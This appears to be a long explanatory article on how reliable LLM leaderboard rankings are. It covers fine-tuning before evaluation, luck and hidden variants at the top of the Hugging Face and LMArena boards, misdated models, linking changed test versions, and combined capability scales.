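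They judged the method by whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and τ for the two mathematics tests rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

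Agreement alone doesn't show that the rankings are right, because fine-tuning might erase the specialised strengths that made models differ and leave an order based mostly on size and training compute. Potential did rise with training compute in these data. But fine-tuning alone did not produce the order, since ranking the base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning already closely matched their later rankings, with an average τ of 0.78.

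The choice of benchmarks also favoured the method somewhat. Zhang and colleagues needed tests with at least 1,000 training examples, and they dropped six that behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. The 24 benchmarks in the study include four tests from version 1 of the leaderboard and none from version 2.

Applying the correction to the leaderboard's archive would be expensive. The 56-model experiment took about 10,000 hours of fine-tuning on Nvidia H100 processors. At the same average time per model, the 4,576 entries of version 2 would take about 800,000 hours. Correcting only a sample of base models would be affordable and would avoid spending most of the money on closely related models. Proprietary models are harder to include, because some companies don't readily let outsiders fine-tune them.

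The choice of practice material can also change a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

### Retests on newer models

The newest base models in the 56-model experiment date from June 2024, a month before Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first posted their paper. Zhang and colleagues used some models from later in 2024 but did not test whether newer models lead at equal compute. The finding therefore covers only the very start of version 2, and it is unknown whether later base models would also lose their lead.

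Wang and Heckel proposed a different form of practice that needs almost no solutions. A model first trains on a single solved problem. It then attempts the test questions many times and is rewarded when an answer matches its most common one. Because the model never sees the correct test answers, this method is less likely than ordinary fine-tuning to teach it new mathematics. To check that the models had not merely adapted to particular questions, the researchers trained them on half a test and found almost the same accuracy on the other half.

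They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to reasoning models that others had made from it. In the developers' published scores, the reasoning models led their base by 27 points on average. After the practice, the lead almost vanished. Part of the drop may come from a change in setup. The earlier scores came from different papers, while the later ones came from a single lab that limited output to 3,072 tokens, which is short for models that reason at length.

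One exception suggests that some recent gains come from more than practice on the tests. A model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much stronger R1 kept a consistent lead over the base model. The researchers concluded that training on a strong model's outputs can improve reasoning in a way that familiarity with the test does not explain.

They also tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on diagnosing patients from hospital records, and both families improved greatly after training on the task. The smallest Gemma model's score rose from 21.9% to 42.3%. Models from 2025 could therefore still score far below their potential on an unfamiliar task, but this does not show whether such training explains their lead over earlier models.

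*OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming agents in a game engine, allows a narrower check for contamination in the most recent models. It has 46 tasks that became public in October 2025 and 38 from April 2026. If leaked questions were helping newer models, they should have gained more on the older tasks. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the extra gain on the older tasks was 2.9 points for GPT models and 0.7 for Claude, but −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The average is slightly below zero with a wide margin of error, so the check could have missed a moderate effect. It also cannot detect training on the test task, which would raise scores on both sets alike.

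## Chance and selection at the top of the ranking

A model can also rank too high through luck, without any training aimed at the tests. A benchmark's questions are a sample of those that could have been asked, and some models happen to score higher on that sample than they would on another. This luck largely averages out over many models, but not at the top of a ranking, because lucky models are more likely to end up there.

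### How the best score comes out too high

Suppose a model could solve 60% of all word problems like those in GSM8K. Its score on the test's 1,319 problems would typically be about 1.3 points too high or too low. Rerunning the test would not reveal the error, because the model would face the same problems and give nearly the same answers.

Suppose that every model on a board has the same ability, and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score is right on average, but the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 points above the true ability, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2 points. If the board grows from 100 entries to 1,000, its top score therefore rises by about 0.7 points on average, even though no model has improved.

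Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) give an extreme example in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*. A program that guesses the outcome of 20 coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. With 1,000 such programs, there is an 18% chance that at least one does so. Someone who saw only the best result might conclude that coin flips are predictable.

Differences in ability among real models make the problem smaller. If abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points and errors still have one of 1 point, the best of 1,000 scores lies about 10 points above the average, and only about 1 of those points is luck. Assuming equal abilities is more accurate when many of the top entries are near copies of one another, as on a board full of merged models.

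Near copies also share much of their luck, however. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two entries. Each error then has a shared part, with a share ρ of the variance, and an individual part with the remaining 1 − ρ. The shared part moves all scores up or down together, so picking the highest score cannot take advantage of it. That leaves

overstatement = √(1 − ρ) × overstatement with independent errors.

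For equally able models and errors of 1 point, the best score is too high by this many points on average:

| Entries | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top scores on real leaderboards are overstated. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, where two of the 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew a random set of 268 tasks, ranked all the entries on it, and compared the winner's score on those tasks with its score on all 500. The winner usually scored higher on the tasks used to select it. After scaling the difference to the full 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score was overstated by 0.9 points.

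The top score on that board rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement. Estimates of the overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. To check the method, the researchers picked the leader using half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. Correcting for the overstatement cut the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

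### Neighbours that the tests cannot separate

Luck also makes the order of models uncertain. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed entry 26%. They put 13 entries in the leading group and could not determine their order from the tests.

Scores on the Hugging Face board were even closer together. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined the answers of 395 models from version 1 to 28,659 questions. For each of the 394 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, they divided the higher model's lead by the standard error of the difference. A lead passes the usual 5% test if this ratio, z, exceeds 1.645. The median z was 0.17, and 391 of the 394 leads failed the test.

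In the 391 other pairs, the higher-ranked model may still be better, but the questions could not show it. The result is also partly due to the number of models on the scale. With 395 models spread over 40 points, neighbours are about 0.1 points apart on average, and the gaps are smaller still in the full archive, which has thousands of models. The top model in the sample led by about 1.05 points, with a standard error of 0.40, which gives a z of 2.61. Two models a few points apart would usually pass the test easily.

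The standard error accounts only for the choice of questions, not for prompt format or answer order, which can also change how models rank.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

A developer can benefit more from chance by privately testing several variants of a model and submitting only the best. Hugging Face kept bad scores on the leaderboard by default, but its harness and test questions were public, so anyone could run the tests before submitting. The leaderboard recorded only the submitted variant, so nobody else knew how many the developer had rejected.

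Yang and Chen model a developer who tests k variants, submits the highest-scoring one and ends up ahead of a rival. Measured in units of its standard deviation, the error in a variant's score has three parts:

error = √ρ_b · Z + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) · F + √(1 − ρ_w) · ε.

Z is luck that all models share, for example from an easy test, and it cancels in comparisons between models. F is luck that only the developer's variants share. The last part, ε, differs between variants, and choosing the best variant tends to select a high ε. The correlation is ρ_w between two of the developer's variants and ρ_b between a variant and the rival.

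The number of hidden variants is unknown, so a standard correction for multiple tries can't be applied. Yang and Chen instead calculate the largest number of variants, k, at which a lead of the observed size would still arise by chance at most 5% of the time. They assume the worst case for the developer, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The result is a curve because k depends on how similar the variants are. Adding identical variants doesn't make a chance lead more likely, while adding independent ones increases the likelihood most.

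The table shows points on the curve for the top model of version 1. The second column gives the number of independent tries that would add as much luck as testing 27 variants, the number Meta tested before one release on another leaderboard. The last column also allows for uncertainty in the standard error and in the correlation with the rival.

| Lowest correlation between siblings | Independent tries equivalent to 27 variants | Variants the lead survives | Variants it survives, with other uncertainties |
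|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 18.5 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 14.0 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 9.2 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 4.8 | 165 | 30 |

If the developer of the top model had tried 27 variants, its lead would hold up only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69. Including the other uncertainties raises that threshold to 0.85. The third-ranked model's lead does not hold up with as few as three variants. On version 2, with 27 variants and a correlation of 0.56, the fourth-ranked model's lead holds up but the first-ranked model's does not.

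Nobody has shown that these developers tried that many variants. The board's public request history contains 10,019 submissions from 1,663 accounts, an average of six each, and 3.2% of accounts submitted at least 27 models. But an account's models may be unrelated, and the history doesn't include private tests. The calculation also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer who builds new variants to improve on the first results.

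For most of the ranking, hidden variants hardly matter, because the leads fail even if each developer tried only one model.

### Why sibling correlation can be 0.46 or 0.92

The curve's accuracy depends on the correlation that goes into it, and that correlation depends heavily on how it is measured. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. When they pooled all 15,361 questions, the median correlation between two versions was about 0.90. It was 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, and the leaderboard ranked models by their average test score.

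The difference comes from the sizes of the tests. MMLU has 14,042 questions, 91% of the pool, so the pooled figure mostly reflects MMLU, on which the siblings correlate at 0.94. Pooling also adds some correlation because all five versions score lower on the same test. The ranking, by contrast, gives each test equal weight. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, so its scores are much less certain than MMLU's and contribute 91% of the variance in the average. The siblings correlate at only 0.40 on GSM8K.

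The correlation of 0.46 is based on the assumption that MMLU could have had different questions on the same 57 subjects. When Yang and Chen redrew whole subjects instead, so that a test might have more law and less physics, the correlation rose to 0.92. Siblings tend to be strong and weak in the same subjects, and MMLU's share of the variance in the average rose from 9% to 87%.

The choice strongly affects the overstatement. With a correlation of 0.46, which suits a claim about performance on these particular subjects, the individual part of the error has 73% of the total standard deviation. With 0.92, which suits a claim about knowledge in general, it has 28%. But a high correlation does not guarantee that a lead survives. Redrawing subjects also makes the top model of version 1 more similar to its rival, and the sibling correlation required for its lead to survive 27 variants rises from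 0.69 to 0.86.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.46 is also unusually wide because it comes from one small family and two tests of very different size. Among 12 families of sibling models that were on version 1, with all six tests, the median correlation was 0.75 when pooled and 0.71 on the ranked score. The lowest correlation for an individual pair was 0.57. The correlation also depends on the training method. Versions of a larger Qwen model that the researchers trained on people's preferences between answers correlated at 0.81 on the ranked score, compared with 0.56 for versions trained on example answers.

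### Private testing on LMArena

The best evidence of hidden variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena and now called Arena. Unlike Hugging Face's board, it includes proprietary models and has no fixed test. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The scores come from a statistical model of the votes in which each model i has a strength π_i and beats model j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

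In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests with samples they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 10 anonymous variants from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Developers could publish a score for the variant they chose and keep the rest private. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the board, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests.

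"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment on how much private testing could raise a developer's score on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A simulation produced larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it, reporting about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 from testing 20 in another.

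LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. In LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points. The response also notes that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap.

The ranges do overlap, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two equally good copies can publish the luckier one, which here ranked four places higher. Ranges of about ±20 points suggest a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. For a new model, 10 to 20 points therefore seems a fair estimate of the gain from luck alone, well below the simulated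 100. Different users judge each sibling model on Arena, so siblings share very little luck. Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero for five pairs of models from the same company, so each extra variant improves the chance of a lucky score nearly as much as an independent try would.

LMArena's better argument is that a model's advantage from luck shrinks as users keep voting after its release. If the new votes equal the old ones in number, they cut the original error roughly in half. Hugging Face's board used a fixed set of questions, so a model that was lucky with them kept that advantage for as long as the board existed.

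LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable where variants really differ, provided that the public gets the variant that was tested. In April 2025, the public did not get the variant of Llama 4 that was tested. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised the version on the board to please human voters and should have made this clearer.

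A developer can gain places even without hiding anything. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated contests in which a developer enters several copies of one model and counts only the best-placed copy. Even under the assumption that the scoring model is correct, a single extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gain was larger on boards with few votes per pair of models.

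#### Unequal access to data

Companies on Arena also receive the prompts users send to their models, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Some OpenAI and Google models appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the startup Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%. Past prompts are useful preparation because many recur, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

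To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% of it from Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The copies' win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. On MMLU they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data had not made the model better in general.

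LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, though ArenaHard's results closely track Arena's rankings. LMArena also objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the board, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about labels, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, at 8.9% of the data, separately from open-weight ones. The two categories add up to 38.6%.

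"The Leaderboard Illusion" reported that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in LMArena contests, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight ones. A retired model's score is based on the prompts users submitted while it was active. If users later ask more questions in Russian or about programming, comparisons with newer models become less reliable.

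#### What LMArena changed

LMArena maintained that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state the policy explicitly in future, which suggests that it had not been fully clear.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two changes in 2025. In July, LMArena began giving more weight to contests between models that rarely appear, which widened the error ranges and produced more ties. In September, it added a "preliminary" tag for models that had been tested anonymously. The tag stays until a model has received enough new votes after its release. LMArena had originally planned to tag only models from developers who tested more than 10 at once.

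Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires developers who get a score before release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. Arena removes the model if they do not. It also keeps a public list of retired models. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and silent retirement.

They leave private selection in place. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several anonymous variants, sends them the results privately, and gives them conversation data from these tests. The tag warns readers that a score may be lucky but doesn't correct it. Dropping the early votes would do more. Arena did this for Claude Fable 5 on four of its boards in July 2026, though the changelog gives no reason.

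### A more crowded top

A small amount of luck now moves a model more places in the Arena ranking than it used to, because the scores are closer together. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, followed 422 models from 59 organisations and averaged their scores over eight categories, such as coding and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%.

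Some of this could happen without any real convergence. As a board lists more models, tenth place represents a higher percentile, so the model there will tend to score closer to the leader. Companies that release many similar models would also fill the top places. The researchers checked the second explanation by counting developers instead of models, and found 2.4 times as many within 100 points of the leader as before. That count can also rise because more developers join, but a single company's variants can't explain all of the crowding at the top.

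With gaps between models half as wide, a model that gains the same 15 points by luck can pass roughly twice as many others. Halving the error takes four times as many votes.

### Uncertain ranks and reliable trends

Scores can show progress over several years even when the differences between successive models are too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose a developer releases 24 models in two years, each truly half a point better than the last, and every score has an independent standard error of 1 point. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard error of 1.4 points. The expected z for each improvement is only 0.35, so almost none of the 23 improvements will be statistically significant. But the last model is 11.5 points better than the first, which gives an expected z of about 8.

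Actual gains on the leaderboard's tests were often larger than that. For example, LLaMA 65B's 37-point lead over GPT-NeoX-20B under MMLU's original code is more than 60 times the standard error of the difference. Luck with the questions cannot explain this lead, though their format may explain part of it.

Even the record score, which luck inflates the most, can give a usable trend over a long period, because only changes in the overstatement affect the slope. With equally able models, growth from 100 entries to 1,000 added 0.7 points to the overstatement. That error would be minor if the record rose by 20 points but serious if it rose by 1. On SWE-bench Verified, seven of the 13 new records in 2025 each raised the top score by at least 0.8 points, for a total rise of at least 5.6 points. That is six times the estimated overstatement, although many of the individual records could have been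 due to luck.

Short-term changes in pace are much less certain. A record can't fall, so a lucky score stands until another model beats it. The series then shows a jump followed by a plateau, even if the underlying models improved steadily. Determining which developer led in a given month, or whether progress slowed over one quarter, requires almost as much precision as separating neighbouring ranks.

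Researchers can use the archive's item-level outputs to remove part of the luck. They can pick the leading model at each date using half of the questions and score it on the other half, since luck on one half does not carry over to the other. They can also track a high quantile of the scores, which is less sensitive than the maximum to a single lucky entry. But if a developer tried many variants on the whole test and chose the best, that variant was probably lucky on both halves, so only new questions can correct for the selection.

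## Dates, changed tests and combined scores

Scores form a trend only if each has the right date and all are on the same scale. The archive's tables omit models' release dates, and Hugging Face replaced all six tests in June 2024, so scores from before and after the change are on different scales.

### Which date to use

The version 2 table has two date columns. Hugging Face's *Feature Request for Leaderboard*, a forum thread, explains that the submission date is when someone asked for a model to be tested, and the upload date is when the model appeared on the company's site, the Hub. Neither column gives the release date, when the public could first use the model, so researchers have to look that up elsewhere.

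Submission dates are the worst substitute for release dates. 01.AI uploaded Yi-34B on 1 November 2023 and its successor, Yi-1.5-34B, on 11 May 2024. The successor's average is 3.3 points higher, but both models have the submission date 12 June 2024 in Hugging Face's table. A chart by submission date would therefore show half a year of progress as a gap between two models on the same day.

Submission dates do not show when a result appeared, either. A user in the thread pointed out that a model new to the board could have been waiting for weeks or months. The request files for version 1 have a second timestamp, apparently for the start of the test run. In two examples from Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Requests*, the waits were 52 minutes and seven days.

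Upload dates are usually much closer to the release. They record when a developer created the model's page, which can be days before the public sees it. According to a table of models on Hugging Face, Meta created the page for Llama 3.1 8B on 14 July 2024, nine days before releasing the model. Nine days hardly matter in a two-year trend. The error is larger when a developer puts new parameters on an old page or when someone uploads a new copy of an old model. Derivatives also have later dates than the pretraining they build on.

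The Hub's "last modified" date is no use for this purpose because it changes whenever a developer edits the model's description, as a user complained on Hugging Face's forum.

Some deleted models have only one date. L-3.1-Science-Writer-8B, for example, is probably missing its upload date, because the board got that date from a page that no longer exists. A study that sorts by upload date could lose such models, which may well be worse than average.

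The table also can't show how models ranked on a given day in the past, since a new run of a model replaced the old one. Arena publishes the full history of its rankings as a single dataset. In that dataset, the average score of the five leading text models rises from just over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500.

### Old models with the same date

Many older models on the Hub appear to date from 2 March 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Hub API Endpoints*, the company gave this date to every page that existed before it began storing creation dates. For example, several demonstrations that Hugging Face featured in its *spaces of the week* list in October 2021 have a creation date in March 2022.

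The board's upload dates very probably have the same flaw, because clefourrier and gblazex changed its software to copy the Hub's creation date into the request files (*store 'downloads' and 'created_at' fields as well*).

OpenAI's GPT-2 came out in 2019, but its date on the Hub is about three years later. Such errors make progress look faster than it was. Suppose a model from March 2019 scores 5 and one from March 2025 scores 35, a gain of 5 points a year. If the older model is misdated to March 2022, the same 30 points appear to have taken three years, or 10 points a year.

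The remedy is to replace these dates by hand with those in the developers' papers or announcements. A script that looks for the affected dates should search for the whole day, not the exact time, because the times vary slightly. The documentation gives 23:29:04, but the time on the page for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular older model, is one second later, and the times for the demonstrations from 2021 are 31 seconds later.

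The leaderboard itself opened only in 2023, so anyone who took the earliest upload date for its start would be about a year out.

### Saturation at both ends

The tests of version 1 became too easy for the best models, a problem called saturation. A simple model of a test shows what this does to a trend. Let x be the amount by which a model's ability exceeds the test's difficulty, and let the share of correct answers be

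σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If ability rises one unit at a time, the scores are 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the gains shrink from 23 points to 3. Someone who drew a trend from the scores would conclude that progress was slowing, even though ability was rising steadily. Errors in a test's answer key can make the scores flatten sooner, because correct answers to those questions are marked wrong.

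The curve is just as flat at the bottom, and Version 2 moved some models there from the top. According to Hugging Face, most models of mid-2024 scored close to chance on GPQA, and few did better than chance on MuSR. Early gains in ability therefore barely show on these tests.

### Joining the two versions

The best models averaged around 80 on version 1 by early 2024. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which led the first version 2 ranking, averaged 43.0. A chart that joined the two series would show a sharp drop in June 2024, even though no model had become worse.

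Adding 37 points to every version 2 score would not make the scores comparable with version 1, because the new tests were harder, covered different skills and used normalised scores. One point on version 1 also represents a larger gain in ability near the top of the scale than in the middle, so no single constant would correct every score.

Educational testers usually compare scores from two exams by finding people who took both. The equivalent here is models that Hugging Face tested on both versions of the leaderboard. The two versions did not run side by side long enough to compare them over a common period. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* last updated its version 1 table on 25 June 2024, the month version 2 opened.

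The simplest method matches the average and the spread of the shared models:

version 2 equivalent = mean₂ + (SD₂ / SD₁) × (version 1 score − mean₁),

where SD is the standard deviation. As an invented example, suppose the shared models average 65 on version 1, with a standard deviation of 8, and 20 on version 2, with a standard deviation of 10. A version 1 score of 73 then corresponds to 30 on version 2. Because of saturation, a curve would usually fit better than this straight line.

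Linking individual tests across versions is safer than linking averages. Hugging Face plotted the models that appeared in both versions and found that MMLU scores correlated reasonably well with scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and that GSM8K scores generally correlated with those on MATH Level 5. It did not publish a conversion formula. IFEval and MuSR have no real counterpart in version 1, and HellaSwag and TruthfulQA have none in version 2.

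Even the two mathematics tests have outliers in both directions. The harness wrongly gave some models 0 on GSM8K, while other models scored high on GSM8K and close to 0 on MATH. The high scorers may have trained on GSM8K questions, but the gap could also arise because MATH is much harder and its old scoring was faulty. A researcher should remove the false zeros before fitting a line and use the corrected MATH scores from February 2025.

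Contamination can bias the link even without visible outliers. Suppose the shared models are mostly from 2024 and contamination raises their GSM8K scores by 7 points. An uncontaminated model from 2023 with the same GSM8K score is better than they are, but the link gives it the same MATH equivalent. This makes early models look too weak and progress look too fast.

Researchers can avoid linking by using only version 2, which includes many older models, such as Yi-34B and Llama 2 7B. Dating models by their release makes the series start well before June 2024. But the older models in the table are those that people still cared about in 2024, and they were probably better than most models of their time. This makes early averages too high and progress look too slow. The bias matters less for the best score at each date, because the best models were the most likely to be tested again.

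### Observational scaling laws

Once the scores are comparable, researchers have to combine several of them into one measure. The leaderboard used a simple average. Another option is the first principal component, a weighted sum whose weights spread the models out the most. Each later component does the same for the differences that the earlier ones leave unexplained.

The first component dominates whenever tests rise and fall together. If p tests have equal spread and every pair has the correlation r, its share of the total variance is

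share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

If seven tests each correlate at 0.77 with the others, the first principal component accounts for 80% of the variance in standardized scores. A large first component therefore shows that models that do well on one test in the set tend to do well on the rest, but it doesn't show why they do.

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used principal components to derive what they called observational scaling laws. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from training compute, and establishing one requires training many models, but they used existing models. According to Kearns, they took scores on seven benchmarks for 77 models, partly from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and reduced them to three components. These explained 96.7% of the variance, and the first alone explained about 80%.

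Their method has two steps. Within each family of models, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = family's rate × log(compute) + family's starting level.

A model's score on some other task follows the S-shaped curve, with capability as the input. Two families can turn compute into capability at different rates, but the same curve links capability to the new task for both, so models from many developers can contribute to one prediction. The researchers fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones more accurately than they could from compute or parameter counts alone.

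### Is the main factor just size?

Kearns tested this approach on 4,395 models from version 2, using 19 of the tasks in BBH. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list, but only 0.11 between a task about sports and one about working out who is lying. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average fell to 0.48.

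Kearns also used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but includes a separate error term for each test. Principal component analysis treats all variation as meaningful, so a quirk in one test's format can end up in the capability score. In the standard version of factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns concluded that this factor was a proxy for model size, and that both it and the first principal component "mistake LLM scale for a capability".

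The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. Size explained only 47% of the variation in the factor. Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of scale, because it ignores how much text a model trained on. And if larger models are more capable, a real general ability would also rise with size.

Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor seems to have broken up because of the change of curve rather than the inclusion of size.

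In a further test, Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the rest of the data. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both were clearly more accurate than size alone, so they must capture more than the number of parameters.

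A factor that rises with model size can still measure how capable models have become. But a study of progress needs to account for compute before treating a rise in the factor as evidence of better methods.

### How the sample changes the factor

A factor or component depends on how the models in the sample differ from one another. Derivatives of the same base have nearly the same knowledge but often differ greatly in how well they follow instructions. With base models of different sizes, it can be the other way round, as some scores from Hugging Face's table show:

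| Model | Kind | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Hindi-Custom-Instruct | Derivative | 30.8 | 46.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Hindi | Derivative | 58.3 | 47.4 |
| QWEN-14B-B100 | Derivative | 77.6 | 46.4 |
| Yi-6B | Base | 28.9 | 22.1 |
| Yi-9B | Base | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Yi-34B | Base | 30.5 | 37.9 |

The three derivatives differ by 47 points on IFEval and 1 point on MMLU-Pro, so their first principal component is almost entirely IFEval. Part of the IFEval spread may come from the test setup, since only QWEN-14B-B100 ran with a chat template. The three base models differ by 3 points on IFEval and 16 on MMLU-Pro, so their first component is almost entirely MMLU-Pro. A scale based on the derivatives' first component would show hardly any progress from Yi-6B to Yi-34B.

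Researchers often rescale all tests to the same spread before combining them, but this does not solve the problem. Among the derivatives, rescaling would give a 1-point difference on MMLU-Pro as much influence as a 47-point difference on IFEval, even though the 1-point difference may be noise.

About nine in ten entries in the archive are derivatives, so a factor fitted to all of them partly reflects what hobbyists chose to change. In a 2024 study that Kearns discusses, Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by removing models they considered redundant, which reduced the version 1 sample from 3,862 to 591. They still found a strong general factor, which suggests that duplicates alone do not create one. Another option is to calculate the weights from one entry per base model and apply them to the whole table. If these weights differ a good deal from those fitted to all entries, the trend depends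 on the sample.

### A common scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address changing tests and combined scores together. Their method places models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. Each score depends on three unknowns:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The search uses no data on dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

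Only differences between capability and difficulty matter, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues gave Winogrande, one of the version 1 tests, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on Winogrande, only 10 points apart. On an imaginary harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, it predicts 14% and 57%.

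The method needs models with scores on several benchmarks, because if no model had been tested on both an old set and a new one, there would be no way to tell how much harder the new set was. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Eight of the benchmarks match all or part of a test on the Hugging Face board, so the same approach could connect the board's two versions.

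It would need some changes first. The formula lets scores fall to 0, but guessing gives 25% on a test with four options, so raw version 1 scores would make weak models look too capable. Scores from outside sources also come from different setups, and when a model had several results, the researchers used the highest. The board's normalised scores would avoid most of these problems.

A single number describes most models fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on software engineering and worse on a test of recognising places from images. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which the second component represented strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. The Hugging Face board had no coding or vision tests,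 so a factor from its archive cannot show this difference between frontier models.

#### Pace and forecasts

From 2023, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete.

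Ho and colleagues tested how well the scale could forecast progress by using only data up to September 2024 and extending the trend by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a cutoff just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. The test therefore shows how far off a linear forecast was after one known change in method, but not how accurate such forecasts usually are.

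A search for a change in the pace of progress found one in the spring of 2024, when the estimated pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is only weak evidence of an acceleration, because the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The estimated date is also several months too early for reasoning models to be the cause.

The researchers looked for signs of training aimed at tests by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published results with those on which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks with published results, or about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

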